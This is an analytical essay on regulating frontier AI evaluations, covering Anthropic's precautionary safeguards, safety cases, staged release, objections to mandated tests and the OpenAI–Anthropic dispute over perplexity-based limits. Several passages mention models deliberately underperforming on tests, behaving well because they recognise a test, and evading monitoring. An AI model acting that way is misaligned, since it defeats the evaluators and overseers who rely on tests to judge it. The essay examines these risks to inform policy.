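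### Treating a capability as present

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger safeguards, which it called ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for earlier models but could no longer do so for Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included filters against requests for help with such weapons and tighter security around the model's weights.

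Getting the decision wrong would have done fairly little harm, because the filters covered a narrow set of subjects. They would refuse some biologists with legitimate questions, but most users would notice nothing. Applying the same rule to hacking would do much more harm, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things.

Eventually the rule also stops being useful for telling models apart, because a company that cannot rule out a capability in one model will rarely be able to rule it out in a stronger successor. Safeguards then matter more, but the rule provides no way to judge whether they are good enough. The third version of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, relies less on fixed triggers and commits the company to publish regular risk reports that consider its models' capabilities and safeguards together. It also drops the company's earlier commitment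 to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

If a law adopted the rule, some developers would accept the safeguards and skip the expensive test. That is tolerable as long as the safeguards work, but nobody would learn how dangerous the models were. The law could still require the test but let developers release their models with the safeguards in place before the results came in.

### A safety argument from the developer

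A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain has required one for offshore oil and gas installations since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to identify what could go wrong and persuade the regulator that it has dealt with those risks.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, apply the idea to AI evaluations. Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that has long warned of catastrophe from advanced AI. They would require developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. For a model that already exists, there are three main assumptions:

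- The evaluators have thought of every way the model could cause serious harm.
- A model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real, dangerous ones.
- The evaluators got the best performance the model is capable of.

Claude Mythos Preview failed on Cooling Tower, getting stuck before it reached the industrial controls. A developer who used that failure to argue that the model could not attack such controls would have had to defend the second assumption, which is why it helps to write these assumptions down.

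Some developers also use today's results to argue that the next model will be safe to train. Barnett and Thiergart list seven assumptions behind such forecasts, including that warning signs will appear long enough before the dangerous ability for someone to act on them. If the assumptions are independent and a reviewer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all seven hold is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. To be 95% sure of all seven, the reviewer would have to be more than 99% sure of each.

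They think developers might be able to justify the assumptions about misuse, because evaluators only have to be better than the likely attackers at finding dangerous abilities. They see no current way to justify the assumptions about an AI system that acts on its own, since it may use abilities or methods that no evaluator thought of. If a developer cannot justify its assumptions, they think the law should stop development.

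A safety case can also convince people that an unsafe system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 public review found that the safety case the manufacturer had written shortly before the crash missed the danger that probably caused the fire, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service must be safe. AI developers will be tempted to make a similar assumption if several earlier models have caused no disaster. The regulator should pay somebody to look for flaws in the argument, because the developer has little reason to keep looking once the argument seems convincing.

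### Staged release and refusal

A developer can release a model to a few customers first and monitor it for serious incidents. If none occur in *n* independent tasks, the highest incident rate *p* still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 100,000 tasks without an incident, the rate is probably below 3 in 100,000. If the developer then opens the model to everyone and they give it 100 million tasks, up to 3,000 incidents would still be consistent with the first stage's results. If the developer instead limits the next stage to 1 million tasks, ten times as many as the first, the figure is about 30.

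The calculation assumes that early customers resemble later ones, but companies choose early customers they trust. A year of good behaviour by banks and software firms is little evidence of what a criminal would do with the model. Staged release therefore works best for faults that ordinary use brings out, such as an agent exceeding its permissions, and protects poorly against harms that are unacceptable even once.

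Early permission also has to end if later evidence is unfavorable. Since 1992 the FDA has been able to approve a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect sign of benefit, provided the company later completes a trial to confirm that benefit. It approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in this way in 2011. Results from the later trial came out in 2019 and showed no benefit, but the manufacturer contested the withdrawal, and the drug kept its approval until April 2023. An AI law could avoid such a delay by making early permission expire unless the developer produces the promised evidence.

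Refusing approval is the safest choice for the public if the danger comes from users. It is less effective if the danger comes from the model itself. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a misaligned model could cause a disaster during training or while only its developer is using it. Refusal also needs a time limit. The hormone-screening programme was late partly because delay cost the pesticide manufacturers nothing. If a regulator could refuse every AI model until a new test was ready, developers would bear the cost of delay, so the regulator would have little reason to hurry.

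### The case against mandated tests

Some researchers object to relying on even up-to-date required tests. Barnett and Thiergart argue that a test can prove that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance. A test therefore sets a lower bound on ability, but a regulator needs an upper bound to clear a model.

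They consider the problem worse for a model's propensities, since good behaviour may mean only that the model recognised the test. If a model fails a capability test on purpose, testers can sometimes reveal the hidden skill by training the model on examples, but they have no examples of attacks that no human has thought of.

They worry that a legally required evaluation gives a "false sense of security". If a statute requires a test, a developer whose model passes can say it has met the legal requirement, and people may take this to mean that the model is safe. They still want evaluations, but they would not wait for a bad result, which they would treat as the last possible moment to act.

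Taken strictly, the argument that tests cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities would also rule out toxicity testing. If none of 20 rats falls ill, up to 14% of all rats could still be vulnerable (at 95% confidence), and people could be more sensitive than rats. Chemical regulators accept this uncertainty and add a safety margin by setting limits for people below the dose that appeared safe in rats. The objection is stronger for AI because nobody knows how large the margin should be, and because a model, unlike a rat, might deliberately underperform on the test. But the objection matters less for a model that fails tasks far easier than the dangerous ones than for a model close to the threshold.

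Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make a political objection in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*. They argue that in other industries, experts and affected groups first agree on a standard, and evaluations then check whether a product meets it, while in AI, companies and governments use evaluations in place of agreed standards. One of their examples is the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 while keeping evaluations central to its work.

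They criticise evaluations for a "fundamental lack of rigor" and think this language gives those evaluations the authority of a long, open process that never took place. It also makes the companies that write the tests look like experts in the tests' subjects, such as child safety or elections. With many benchmarks and little agreement on which to use, a company can choose the ones that suit it. A test's design also contains political choices, such as whose safety counts and which languages matter, that look like technical details once they are built into a score.

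Their evidence consists mostly of what companies and officials have said, so it supports the claim about legitimacy better than the claim about rigour. They want standards to be agreed before evaluations, with the public represented. This is slow, since Europe needed three years to produce its first AI standard. They note that groups of private firms began to write technical standards faster around the 1980s by leaving out other interests, but they object to that shortcut. Agreed standards can also be scientifically poor, as with the classical lethal-dose test, which OECD countries agreed on and kept for two decades. Still, they identify a real risk in any law that lists approved tests, because being listed makes a test look better founded than it may be.

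If a legislature drops its required tests and instead asks developers to prove that their models are safe, reviewers will still have to decide whether tests are valid. For example, a developer might claim that its model cannot break into a hardened network. No theory predicts a model's hacking ability from its size or training data, so the developer will have to support the claim with tests. Reviewers will then have to judge those tests without an agreed method to compare them with.

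Requiring a developer to argue that its system is safe changes who bears the consequences of a bad test. A developer that only has to pass a required test has done its duty even if the test is worthless, whereas one that has to argue for safety must defend the test it used. A state-of-the-art clause similarly makes a company responsible for its choice of method. This is a good reason to require an argument as well as a test, but not to stop working on valid tests.

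### Strict approval and adaptive testing

How much a law should demand before release depends partly on the product. Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* summarises case studies of eight fields, from aviation to genome editing, which the company commissioned from outside experts. In all eight, policymakers had to trade safety against aims such as efficiency and innovation, and their early choices were hard to undo.

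In aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals, products must pass strict tests before they come into use. These tests give strong assurance but are expensive and slow to adapt, and many were introduced after well-documented disasters. Cybersecurity and banking have more adaptive systems because what is being tested depends so much on its surroundings. Testers in these fields often look for risks, and their findings don't necessarily lead to enforcement. In genome editing and nanoscience, experts found it hard to set thresholds before they knew how people would use the technology.

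Microsoft sells AI and would have to comply with strict approval rules, so it has an interest in the flexible model. But in its summary it also credits strict testing with providing assurance, and it asks for more rigour and standardisation in AI tests. The experts on pharmaceuticals also raised a possible trade-off between testing before approval and monitoring afterwards. The Makena case suggests that this trade-off can arise because a company has less to gain from finding out that its product doesn't work once the product has official approval.

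Bank stress tests show that a test can change every year and still have legal force. Each year the US Federal Reserve makes up a new hypothetical recession and calculates how much the largest banks would lose in it. Since 2020 the result has helped set how much capital each bank must hold. Banks know what kind of test to expect but cannot prepare for one particular recession. They have complained for years that the Federal Reserve kept too much of its method secret, and several of their trade groups sued over it in December 2024. An AI regulator that rewrote its tests every year would get the same complaint.

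The strict model suits AI best where the danger is severe and depends little on the user's purpose, as with help in making a biological weapon. An AI system's reliability as a medical or legal assistant varies with where it is used, so tests of reliability need to be closer to the adaptive kind.

### A limit based on one general measure

In November 2026 OpenAI suggested a way to avoid choosing a separate test for each danger. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that AI companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a probability of one in four to the fragment of text that actually comes next, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss, and lower values of both are better.

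Companies already use the measure during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that the measure has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Pachocki suggested that companies could adopt common limits on the measure and not cross each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman then called for agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with safeguards in place before each step up.

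On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The most basic is that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn from feedback to solve problems and write code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number.

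| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Like the tests that Barnett and Thiergart criticise, a model's loss indicates the least it can probably do, not the most.

A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), says Kaplan also warned that the measure is easy to game, because a company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model is just as strong, at almost no cost. A limit of this kind would give companies a reason to seek worse scores, when they usually seek better ones. Even without gaming, the figures are hard to compare because, as thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out, they vary with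 the training data and with how a company's software splits text into fragments. A regulator could partly fix this by running every model on the same secret text, but that would not catch a company that had altered the model itself.

The remaining drawback is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning instead, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

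The two companies disagree less than the headlines suggest. Kaplan himself says that Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss and add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors would check these measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a similar set, covering AI's share of the research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company uses its computing power. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one. But the score for finished models comes from benchmarks, so somebody still has to show that the benchmarks are relevant and replace them as they saturate.

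Lawmakers have already tried a single general measure, the amount of computation used in training. Faisal reports that Kaplan's article repeats a disclosure by Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. That is below the threshold in California's SB 53, though some of those models were among the most capable in the world at release. Training methods improved faster than the legislators had allowed for.

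Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule that depends less on measurement. After training a model that advances the frontier, a company would wait a fixed number of days before using it for AI research. Somebody would still have to decide which models advance the frontier, but a rough answer would be enough. Evaluators could test the model during the wait. Little is lost by waiting if the model turns out to be harmless, but if no valid test is ready when the wait ends, the regulator will have to fall back on one of the other rules.
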